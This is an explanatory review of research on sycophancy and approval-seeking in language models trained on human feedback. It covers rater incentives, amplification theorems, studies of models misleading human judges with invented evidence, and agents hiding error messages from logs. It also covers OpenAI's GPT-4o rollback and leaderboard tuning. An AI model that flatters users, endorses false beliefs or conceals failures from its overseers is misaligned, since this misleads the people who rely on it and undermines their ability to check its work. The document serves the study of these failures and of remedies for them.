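Raters who predict approval instead of judging quality could give unstable ratings and prefer confident answers. But ratings could also be unstable because raters hold no firm view, and raters could prefer confident answers because they sincerely trust a confident tone. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to collect both each rater's own judgment and their prediction of other people's choices, under different pay rules.

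Such a test could use pairs with known right answers, including some in which the more fluent answer, A, contains an error and the plainer answer, B, is correct. For each pair, a rater would give three responses:

- the preference label that goes into the dataset
- their own view of which answer is better, with pay for matching the known right answer
- their estimate of how many other raters will choose A, with pay for accuracy

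The researchers would randomly assign raters to earn a flat fee for the label, a bonus for matching the majority, or a bonus for being right. The table shows what to expect from different raters on a pair where response A is fluent but wrong.

| Type of rater | Own view | Expected majority | Label for a flat fee | Label when paid for matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the error and always reports it | B | A | B | B |
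| Finds the error but follows the pay | B | A | B | A |
| Believes the fluent answer | A | A | A | A |
| Chooses at random | No steady view | No steady view | A or B | A or B |

A rater who wants to please a supervisor might choose A even if paid a flat fee. The researchers could detect this by telling some raters which answers the supervisor tends to like and checking whether those raters' labels change while their own views stay the same.

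The most informative pairs would be those on which a rater's own view differs from their prediction. If 10% of pairs were like this, 100 raters labeling 50 pairs each would provide 500 such cases under each pay rule. The researchers could count how often the label followed the prediction instead of the rater's own view.

The order of the questions could affect the answers. Raters who are asked for a prediction first may think about the majority when they otherwise wouldn't. If they give the label first, they may defend it when they later give their own view, as some of Wu's participants defended choices they hadn't made. The researchers could vary the order and have a separate group provide only labels.

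Two earlier experiments each used part of this design. Boun My and colleagues collected players' own estimates alongside their paid reports, and Shaw and colleagues varied the pay rules in real annotation work. Using both methods on chatbot answers would show how many preference labels change when raters have a reason to predict approval.

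## Experiments on models trained to win approval

In the fluent-error example, training amplified a bias in the raters' votes. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens. They studied models that endorse a false belief the user has stated or implied, but their main theorem applies to any behaviour, including writing fluent errors.

### How training enlarges a tilt

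Shapira and colleagues measure the strength of optimisation by β, which is 1 divided by the weight of the penalty for drifting from the base model that training starts from, so a lighter penalty means stronger optimisation. The model that best balances reward against this penalty assigns each answer its base-model probability multiplied by e^(β × reward), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

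The theorem follows from this formula. For any behaviour, and with both terms on the right calculated over the base model's answers to a prompt,

change in frequency = Cov(behaviour, e^(β × reward)) / average of e^(β × reward)

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The average of the weight e^(β × reward) is always positive, so training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour has a positive covariance with that weight.

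In the fluent-error example, suppose the base model writes A-type answers (fluent, with an error) and B-type answers (plainer and correct) equally often, and all answers of one type get the same reward. The share of A-type answers after training is the sigmoid of β times A's reward minus B's reward, with the subtraction done first.

| Optimisation strength (β) | A's share if all raters check and report honestly | A's share if 30% check and all report honestly | A's share if 30% check and all checkers vote A |
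|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 54% | 71% |
| 1 | 5% | 57.5% | 86% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 65% | 97% |
| 5 | Under 0.1% | 82% | Over 99.9% |

At a strength of 1, the trained model writes A exactly as often as the raters voted for it. At higher strengths, it writes the majority's choice more often than the raters voted for it. That helps when most raters have found the error and hurts when most have missed it.

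The shift also depends on how often the base model produces each type. Shapira and colleagues note that training amplifies very little when the base model is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes, because it then gives nearly the same kind of answer every time. This consistency protects against a small tilt better than a large one. If only 1% of the base model's answers were A-type, training at a strength of 2 would raise that share to 1.8% with the honest labels but to 28% with the conforming ones.

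Under weak optimisation, a behaviour spreads if answers that show it have a higher average reward than answers that don't. Stronger optimisation gives more influence to answers with exceptionally high rewards. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user and score 1, while the other half correct the user, with 10% of these corrections scoring 5 and the rest 0. Agreeing answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.5, so weak optimisation makes agreement more common. But above a strength of about 0.3, the high-scoring corrections make agreement less common than it was at the start, and at a strength of 1 it falls from 50% to 15%. A few agreeing answers with extremely high scores could instead make agreement more common under strong optimisation.

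Developers can also use a reward model without further training, through best-of-N sampling, which means sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. In the fluent-error example, the best of four answers would be A-type 94% of the time, because a B-type answer is kept only if all four samples are B-type. Honest and conforming labels give the same figure, since only the ranking matters and both rank A first. In practice, rewards vary within each type, so the size of the gap between the types would still make some difference.

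### From raters' votes to a reward gap

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can teach a reward model to prefer agreement. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, then average the results. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula and the developer has unlimited data, this average equals the mean reward for agreeing answers minus the mean reward for correcting ones. If the choices don't fit the formula, the average still predicts which kind of answer gets the higher mean reward, as long as the average is large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors.

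An audit that counts only wins can wrongly predict that optimisation will increase agreement. Suppose four-fifths of the agreeing answers beat a correction 65% of the time, and the remaining fifth are so bad that they win only 5% of the time. Weak optimisation would reduce agreement because the agreeing answers' average log odds of winning are −0.09, even though they win 53% of comparisons overall.

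Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer agreement: a rater may favour the answer that feels more supportive, or may share the user's mistaken belief. A rater who predicts that others will favour agreement would also choose the answer that agrees. The researchers conjecture, but didn't test, that models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person is likely to hold the belief expressed in the prompt.

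They did test whether existing reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions in which the user either suggested an answer or challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that supported the user had the higher average score.

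The reward models favoured correction on most prompts. The share is uncertain, because the instructions to agree may have made the agreeing answers more encouraging in style, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or sentiment. At least one prompt asked for the model's favourite colour, so it contained no false belief to correct.

The researchers then sorted the prompts by whether agreement had scored higher, and applied best-of-N sampling to ordinary answers from a different model. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored higher and less common on the others. This result partly follows from the method, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. But the sorting used answers written on instruction, so the test shows that the difference in scores carries over to answers a model gives without being told to agree.

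### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derived a correction. On prompts that contain a false belief, the developer subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every agreeing answer. The smallest amount that stops training from increasing agreement on a prompt is

penalty = (1/β) × ln(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

where the weight is e^(β × reward). If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is needed. Of all the models that agree no more often than the base model, the one trained with this penalty stays closest to what ordinary training would have produced.

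If the user believed the fluent error in the example, the penalty would equal A's lead in reward, which is 0.30 with the honest labels and 1.82 with the conforming ones. In both cases, A's share would return to 50%. The penalty stops training from making the model endorse the error more often, but a base model that already endorses it half the time would continue to do so.

A developer would need a reliable way to detect both agreement and false beliefs. Agreement can be implicit, for example when an answer mentions only the facts that suit the user. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Fluent errors unrelated to the user's beliefs are even harder to penalize. A penalty on fluency would also lower the scores of correct fluent answers, so someone would have to check which answers contain errors.

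Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. No one has yet tested whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

### Which answers people preferred

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early test of whether human feedback contributes to sycophancy. They first showed that five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, were sycophantic in several ways. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

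To look for a cause, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness. They fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these features. Its predictions were correct for 71.3% of new pairs, about the same accuracy as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

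Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors of whether raters preferred an answer, though not always the strongest. No single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

Best-of-N sampling with Claude 2's reward model reduced two kinds of sycophancy, but two kinds increased during Claude 2's training, one of which was giving more favourable feedback on work the user liked. Sycophancy was present before that training began, so imitating human text and example answers probably contributed too.

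Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. They picked each endorsement from 4,096 attempts to make it as persuasive as possible. Claude 2's reward model scored the endorsement above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. The endorsement usually scored below a correction with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored higher 45% of the time.

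People also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. These raters hadn't written the prompts and couldn't look anything up. Some of their mistakes were probably sincere.

A much larger follow-up suggests that the general preference for agreement is weaker than people often assume. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers in three datasets were and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In a check on 299 examples, the grader matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

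| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Share won by the more agreeable answer when the two differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The tilt in the first two datasets is close to that in the honest version of the fluent-error example, where A won 57.5% of the votes. But the datasets' figures include many cases in which the user was right and deserved agreement. When users made valid factual claims, the more agreeable response won about 14 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one in both datasets.

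The datasets differed most when users were wrong. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website vote on answers to their own prompts. It was 3.4 points in the Anthropic data, for which paid workers chose answers as if they had written the request, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries to study differences in values. This fits the conjecture that people are more lenient towards answers to their own prompts, but the datasets also differ in their topics, instructions and participants.

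The two results don't conflict, because Sharma and colleagues compared answers while holding other features constant, whereas Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the overall gap. A reward model could learn to favor agreement from examples with valid claims and then also favor agreement with invalid ones.

Neither analysis involved training a model on altered labels to see what changed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closer in a separate experiment with AI judges. They chose 20 values likely to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write two sets of grading criteria for each, one emphasising the value and one emphasising its opposite. One set included an instruction to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the judges'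 scores.

| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement when the criteria emphasised the value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points |
| 250 | 1.07 points |
| 500 | 1.66 points |
| 1,000 | 2.95 points |

By the end, all 20 models trained with the emphasised value agreed inappropriately more often than their counterparts, on average 39.9% of the time compared with 36.9%. The difference kept growing, consistent with the amplification theorem, but it was small even though the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, some models agreed inappropriately more often than their counterparts and others less often.

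### When approval rose and correctness did not

Researchers need tasks with known answers to test whether approval can rise without correctness. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. The researchers trained small models, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 7B, and had people judge their answers to 250 questions per task before and after training.

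The story-question experiments used one reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. In the programming experiments, the model earned reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem. These tests stood in for human raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
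|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. To keep the comparison fair, the last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

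The human judges had no reason to predict anyone's approval. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on a story question and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they also earned more for correct verdicts on the programming task. They spent about as long on the trained models' answers as on answers from before the training. But they had only three minutes per story question and ten per program, and the trained models' errors were harder to spot. After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included more convincing invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote.

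The story results are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and found that the reward models never received the story. The model in training received only the story's opening, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When they reran the original set-up, the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time. With no way to find or recognise the right answer, a model could improve its score only by arguing more persuasively.

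Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with the full story, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the story explains most of the gain in accuracy, while the newer model or the added reasoning may explain why accuracy stopped falling.

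They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. The programming result is still open to question, because the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, since real raters often can't check long documents, but the paper itself didn't mention this.

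The two studies suggest that the gap between approval and correctness depends on what the reward can detect. In the original story experiment, the reward model couldn't compare answers with the story, much like a team of raters who don't check answers. Once it could, training on general human preferences made answers more accurate. When Wen and colleagues trained directly on correctness, accuracy also improved, and the models misled people far less often.

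### Raters who see only part of the work

Sometimes raters can't check an AI's work because they don't see the evidence. For example, an AI agent that browses the web or runs software does much of its work out of sight. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved what training on approval leads to in this situation.

In their model, the rater sees part of what the AI did and forms a belief about the rest. When comparing two runs, the rater tends to choose the one with the higher expected value under that belief. The rater is sincere and cares about what really happened. But standard training treats each choice as if the rater had seen everything, so with unlimited data it finds the AI whose work looks best to the rater.

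Their main example is an agent that installs software and can keep error messages out of the log. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a failed installation is worth −5 if the error is visible and −6 if it is hidden, because a hidden fault is harder to fix later, while a computer the agent never touched is worth 0. When the rater sees a log with no errors, they think there is an 80% chance that the agent did nothing and a 20% chance that it hid a failure. The clean log therefore has an expected value of −1.2, which is 3.8 points better than the visible failure. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the rater prefers the hidden failure 98% of the time. They would favor the visible failure only if they thought a clean log was more than 83% likely to conceal a failure.

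The general proof compares how good a model's work looks with how good it is. Averaged over everything the model does,

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

Suppose the model that looks best has a lower true value than the model that is best. Its apparent value is at least as high as the other model's, so the left-hand side of the equation is larger for it. The rater must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both.

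Lang and colleagues call the first of these deceptive inflation, as when the agent hides errors. They call the second overjustification if the agent gives up real value to make a good impression, for example by filling the log with needless detail. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

A developer who knew what raters believed could correct for this. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose treating feedback as a judgment of what the rater thinks the AI did. In an early robotics experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes approved of a robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball but was only in front of it. Their approval is good evidence that they value grasping. Lang and Forré show mathematically that such feedback can reveal the rater's values completely if the rater's beliefs cover enough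 different combinations of features. They suggest using large AI models to approximate those beliefs, but they haven't tested this.

The correction would work for the raters in the fluent-error example who think A is correct, because their votes would count in favour of correct answers. It would fail for checkers who vote for A knowing it is wrong, because a developer with an accurate record of their beliefs would conclude that they like errors. The method relies on raters reporting what they value given what they believe, which raters who predict approval don't do.

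### Tracking approval and aiming at it

These results support the claim that training can shift a model's outputs towards what raters favour, even where that differs from what is correct. They do not establish the stronger claim that the model internally represents what an evaluator will approve of and chooses its answers for that reason. A model could write fluent errors without any such representation, because training has made confident phrasing more likely.

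The amplification theorem concerns only outputs. It describes how the probabilities of answers change and would hold for any system that fits the formula, whatever happens inside it. The partial-observability theorem likewise defines deceptive inflation by the rater's errors, so a model can meet the definition without intending to deceive. The human judgments that Wen and colleagues collected are also evidence about outputs.

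In one test, Sharma and colleagues chose 15 famous poems that every assistant could attribute correctly, then asked for an analysis of each in a prompt that named the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the user's mistake. They weren't simply ignorant of the right answer, but they may have had a habit of accepting what a prompt says.

Changing the audience is more informative, because a fixed habit such as fluent phrasing would stay the same for every reader. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, a one-paragraph profile of the user before a message written to elicit agreement with that user. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 0.3 to 21.4 percentage points, with an average of 7. A profile of a different person made little difference. The models were using information about the particular user, as a model that predicts approval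 would. But models also learn from human text in which people with certain backgrounds hold certain views, and they may continue that pattern without representing anyone's approval.

Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on the model they had trained. The probe did little better than chance, although the one it was based on had been nearly perfect at detecting when a deliberately sabotaged model was about to write flawed code.

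That result doesn't rule out a representation of approval in the model. Researchers had built the original probe from a model's yes and no answers to questions such as whether it was a helpful AI, and approval may be represented quite differently. The model's wrong answers may also have been errors it had not detected, in which case there would have been no knowing deception to find.

A better test would look for internal activity that predicts a particular evaluator's verdict even among equally correct answers. Researchers would then alter that activity and see whether the model's answers moved towards or away from what the evaluator likes. They could also describe to the model an evaluator with unusual tastes that the training data never rewarded. A model that aims at approval should adapt to those tastes, while one that has only learned to be fluent and agreeable should not.

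Which remedies would last depends on whether a model has only learned to agree with users or aims at approval. If it has only learned to agree, penalizing agreement removes most of the problem. If it aims at approval, the same penalty encourages it to find other ways of pleasing the evaluator, including ones the agreement detector misses.

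## Approval signals in deployed chatbots and leaderboards

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

### A new reward from users' thumbs

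In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI traced the sycophancy of its April ChatGPT update partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, covering matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. It believes that the new signal and the update's other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

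Adding a new signal can weaken the effect of an existing one, even when the existing signal is unchanged. Suppose a candid answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, but 2 points lower on users' thumbs ratings. Suppose also that the base model writes both answers equally often and the optimisation strength is 2.

| Weight on users' thumbs | Candid answer's lead in total reward | Flattering answer's share after training |
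|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1.0 | 12% |
| 20% | +0.4 | 31% |
| 40% | −0.2 | 60% |

If two changes each moved 20% of the weight towards users' approval, the candid answer would still score higher when engineers tested either change alone, but not when they tested both together. OpenAI described a similar case in which each change had looked beneficial individually.

Nobody paid the users to match a majority, so they had no reason to predict anyone else's approval. Someone who clicked thumbs-up on a flattering answer probably liked it. The reward predicted approval by scoring the kinds of answer that users tend to like more highly, and training taught the model to produce them.

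A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also records only a first reaction to a single answer, usually without a more candid answer to compare it with. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on giving too much weight to short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### Why the tests didn't stop the launch

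Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and the automated test results were generally good. But some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but had no pre-launch test for it. It launched the model based on the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

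The user test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the new reward also used. A model trained to earn those ratings should do well on the test even if its answers have got worse. The expert testers judged by a different standard.

OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It then promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give hands-on testing more weight, and block launches over behaviour problems even if user tests look good. It also said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback. Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, but flattery that users later regret should score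 lower on it.

The episode shows that a reward for approval can get through a leading company's checks and affect a great many people within days. It's unclear how much of the change came from the thumbs data, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher training data. OpenAI said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Isolating the cause would require training versions that each leave out one change, and OpenAI reported no such comparison in its review. Companies often ship several changes together, so evidence from deployed systems seldom identifies a single cause.

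### How much agreement users want

If users always preferred more agreement, training on their approval would make chatbots steadily more sycophantic. A study by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues, described by Lee (2026) in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, seems to support this worry. In an experiment with 2,405 people, those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or reconcile. They also trusted that chatbot more and were more eager to use it again.

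Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that making a chatbot more sycophantic can lower users' approval of it. Their 1,500 participants made economic decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give away, sometimes after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. When the researchers instructed it to be more sycophantic, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

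The two results are compatible. Cheng's team compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that resisted agreeing, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann started from ordinary models' existing level of sycophancy, which they suggest may be close to what users like best. If so, training on approval would keep chatbots about as agreeable as they are now.

### How visitors' votes become rankings

Developers also use approval to compare finished models. On Chatbot Arena, a website that began as a research project at UC Berkeley in 2023, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena. It was still adding models in October 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

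The operators fit the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes, as engineers do when they train a reward model, but they give each model one score instead of scoring each answer. Beating a strong model therefore counts for more than beating a weak one, and two models can be ranked even if no voter has compared them directly. On the site's scale, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them.

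In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and advertised a leaderboard score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. That version ranked second, but Meta had released a different one for download. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this standard version later ranked 32nd. The leaderboard's operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's head-to-head contests. Its answers tended to be longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised for human preference.

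Meta had labeled the version experimental, and the site's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models' scores were close together. But someone who chose Maverick for its ranking would have downloaded a version that visitors liked much less.

Tuning a model for these votes differs from Keynes's beauty contest, in which entrants try to predict each other's choices. Visitors gain nothing by backing the winner, so they can simply pick the answer they like. The developer predicts average opinion, but visitors don't try to guess what the developer expects. The developer is optimising an imperfect measure of quality, and the result depends on what visitors notice and like.

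Votes seem to largely reflect merit. In an economic analysis of the site's data, Caoui attributes 61% of the average user's welfare gain (71% for coding) to improvements in models' intelligence.

### Picking the best of many versions

A developer can also raise its score by testing many versions and publishing only the best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before launching Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

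Part of the gain from testing many versions of a model and keeping the best score is luck. If a company tests 27 equally good versions, and random variation in the votes gives each score a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names and got scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between.

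LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes how much this matters. The two scores had overlapping margins of error, and the effect of luck shrinks as new votes arrive. The operators put the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave much larger figures, but those depended on how much variation between versions the researchers assumed. Their text also gives both 100 points for ten versions and 50 points for twenty. The operators promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once.

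New votes don't remove the advantage of a version that visitors really prefer. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. The operators argue that it is good to help developers find their best models. That is true if visitors prefer the version with better answers, but if they prefer the one with a more pleasing style, extra votes will only make the ranking more certain.

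Singh and colleagues also trained a small model on varying amounts of data from the site. With none, it won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site. With 70% of its training data from the site, it won 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. The operators objected that an AI judge, not human visitors, had decided the ArenaHard results. The flat MMLU score is also weak evidence that the gains were superficial, since training on chat prompts wouldn't necessarily teach a model new facts.

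### Correcting votes for style

The site's operators have tried to separate a model's style from the substance of its answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the voting formula:

P(left answer wins) = sigmoid(left model's strength − right model's strength + style effect)

The style effect depends on differences in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages. The researchers divide the difference in length by the combined length, so 20 extra words matter much more in a short answer than in a long one. Fitting the formula gives the strength each model would have if both answers had the same style.

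Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The experimental Maverick fell from second to fifth, and it fell further when Chen, Chiang and colleagues also corrected for emoji and tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. They found that answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and that the number of emoji made almost no difference once they had accounted for the other features.

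Both teams caution that they only observed votes and didn't vary style experimentally. A longer answer may win because it explains its reasoning, and the correction then removes credit the answer deserves. The correction also leaves in any advantage from traits it doesn't measure, such as agreeing with a visitor's mistaken claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena's voters tended to favour agreement even with invalid moral claims.

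### Whether sycophancy has declined

Newer models are much less likely to give up a correct answer when a user challenges it. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 published tests on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed a finding as expired if the trend across models had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. Six of the 11 findings about sycophancy and deception had expired, including the one about abandoning correct answers. But models' tendency to praise what the user already likes had grown stronger.

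Older tests may now be too easy to reveal sycophancy. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used one to test four recent models and reports no sycophancy in 22 of 24 combinations of model, question type and prompting method. It attributes this to a floor effect. The sample was small, and one of the tested models also graded the answers.

Tests of subtler agreement show less progress. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, the models were about as sycophantic as the chatbot in their experiment, and sycophancy showed no upward trend in newer models. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini, all now superseded. The average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 in Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0.

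The problem also remains large when people ask for personal advice. In the study Lee describes, people endorsed users' conduct 39% of the time, and chatbots did so 49 percentage points more often across the 11 models. In about 2,000 cases where most commenters on an online forum had blamed the person telling the story, the chatbots took that person's side 51% of the time.

Sycophancy has declined most clearly on questions with known answers. One possible reason is that developers can easily check whether a model has abandoned a correct answer and train it not to. Praise and personal advice have no correct answer to check against, so developers have to rely more on what people approve of.

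Reducing sycophancy may not always improve decisions much. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to the ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, even though the chatbot mostly argued for what each person already favoured. The conversations also made people slightly more accurate on questions with right answers. The researchers think people allowed for the chatbot's slant and learned from the information it gave.

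### Estimating which users to trust

Users know what they wanted from a prompt, but a company can't easily check how carefully they vote. It can't slip in test questions with known answers, because users write their own. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, proposed a way around this for ChatGPT's comparison mode, which sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. The company would generate the answers with two different models, one stronger than the other, and track how often each user picks the stronger model's answer. On average,

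share of votes for the stronger model = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

where μ is the share that fully attentive users would give it, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for careful voting. If μ is 80%, a user who picks the stronger model 65% of the time has an estimated attentiveness of 0.5. The company would then train only on votes from the more attentive users.

Cai and Li tested filtering out careless users' votes in a simulation of 400 users with 50 votes each. In one comparison, a model trained on all the votes beat its starting version 58% of the time, and one trained only on votes from the most attentive 80% of users beat it 64% of the time. When the two answers came from the same model, filtering made no difference, because attentive and careless users both split their votes evenly.

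The method assumes that careless users vote at random, so it can't correct for a shared preference for flattery. If the stronger model also flatters more, users who vote for flattery will look especially attentive. A specialist who often finds the weaker model's answers more accurate will look careless, and the company will discard their votes.

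## The case for predicting approval on purpose

Developers sometimes need a prediction of what other people will approve of, even though such predictions are a problem when they asked for the rater's own judgment. A company that wants to know whether most users will find a joke offensive learns little from one rater's own reaction to it. People also know things about each other that a survey of their own opinions misses.

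### Whose judgment the developer wants

Coyne distinguishes three jobs a rater might do. Under the extension model, raters apply the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. Under the evidence model, they provide information about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. Under the authority model, a representative group of raters helps decide how the system should behave, and the designers have reason to follow its decision even if they disagree.

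Predicting what the designers want is the right approach under extension. A rater who dislikes exclamation marks but knows the company wants an excited tone should pick the excited answer. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category, and its agreement cutoff makes sense as a test of how well contractors could stand in for the researchers.

When raters are given authority to decide for themselves, predicting what the company would approve of defeats the purpose. Suppose a representative panel of 100 people would split 60–40 on whether a chatbot should comment on a political dispute. If many of them vote for what they think the company wants, the recorded vote might be 90–10, and the company could cite public support for its own preference. Coyne calls a mixture of authority and extension "flatly inconsistent", because choosing or correcting raters to match the designers removes the independence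 that gives the panel its standing. The mixture can also make the company look less responsible for choices it has in effect made itself.

Under the evidence model, whether raters should predict approval depends on what designers want evidence about. If designers want to know whether a claim is true, a rater who guesses their opinion tells them nothing new. If they want to know what a community finds offensive, they can ask a representative sample of its members for their own reactions, or ask people who know the community to predict its reaction. Coyne also allows for a case where the extension and evidence models give the same answer. If designers want raters to find the truth, raters serve them best by ignoring the designers' opinions.

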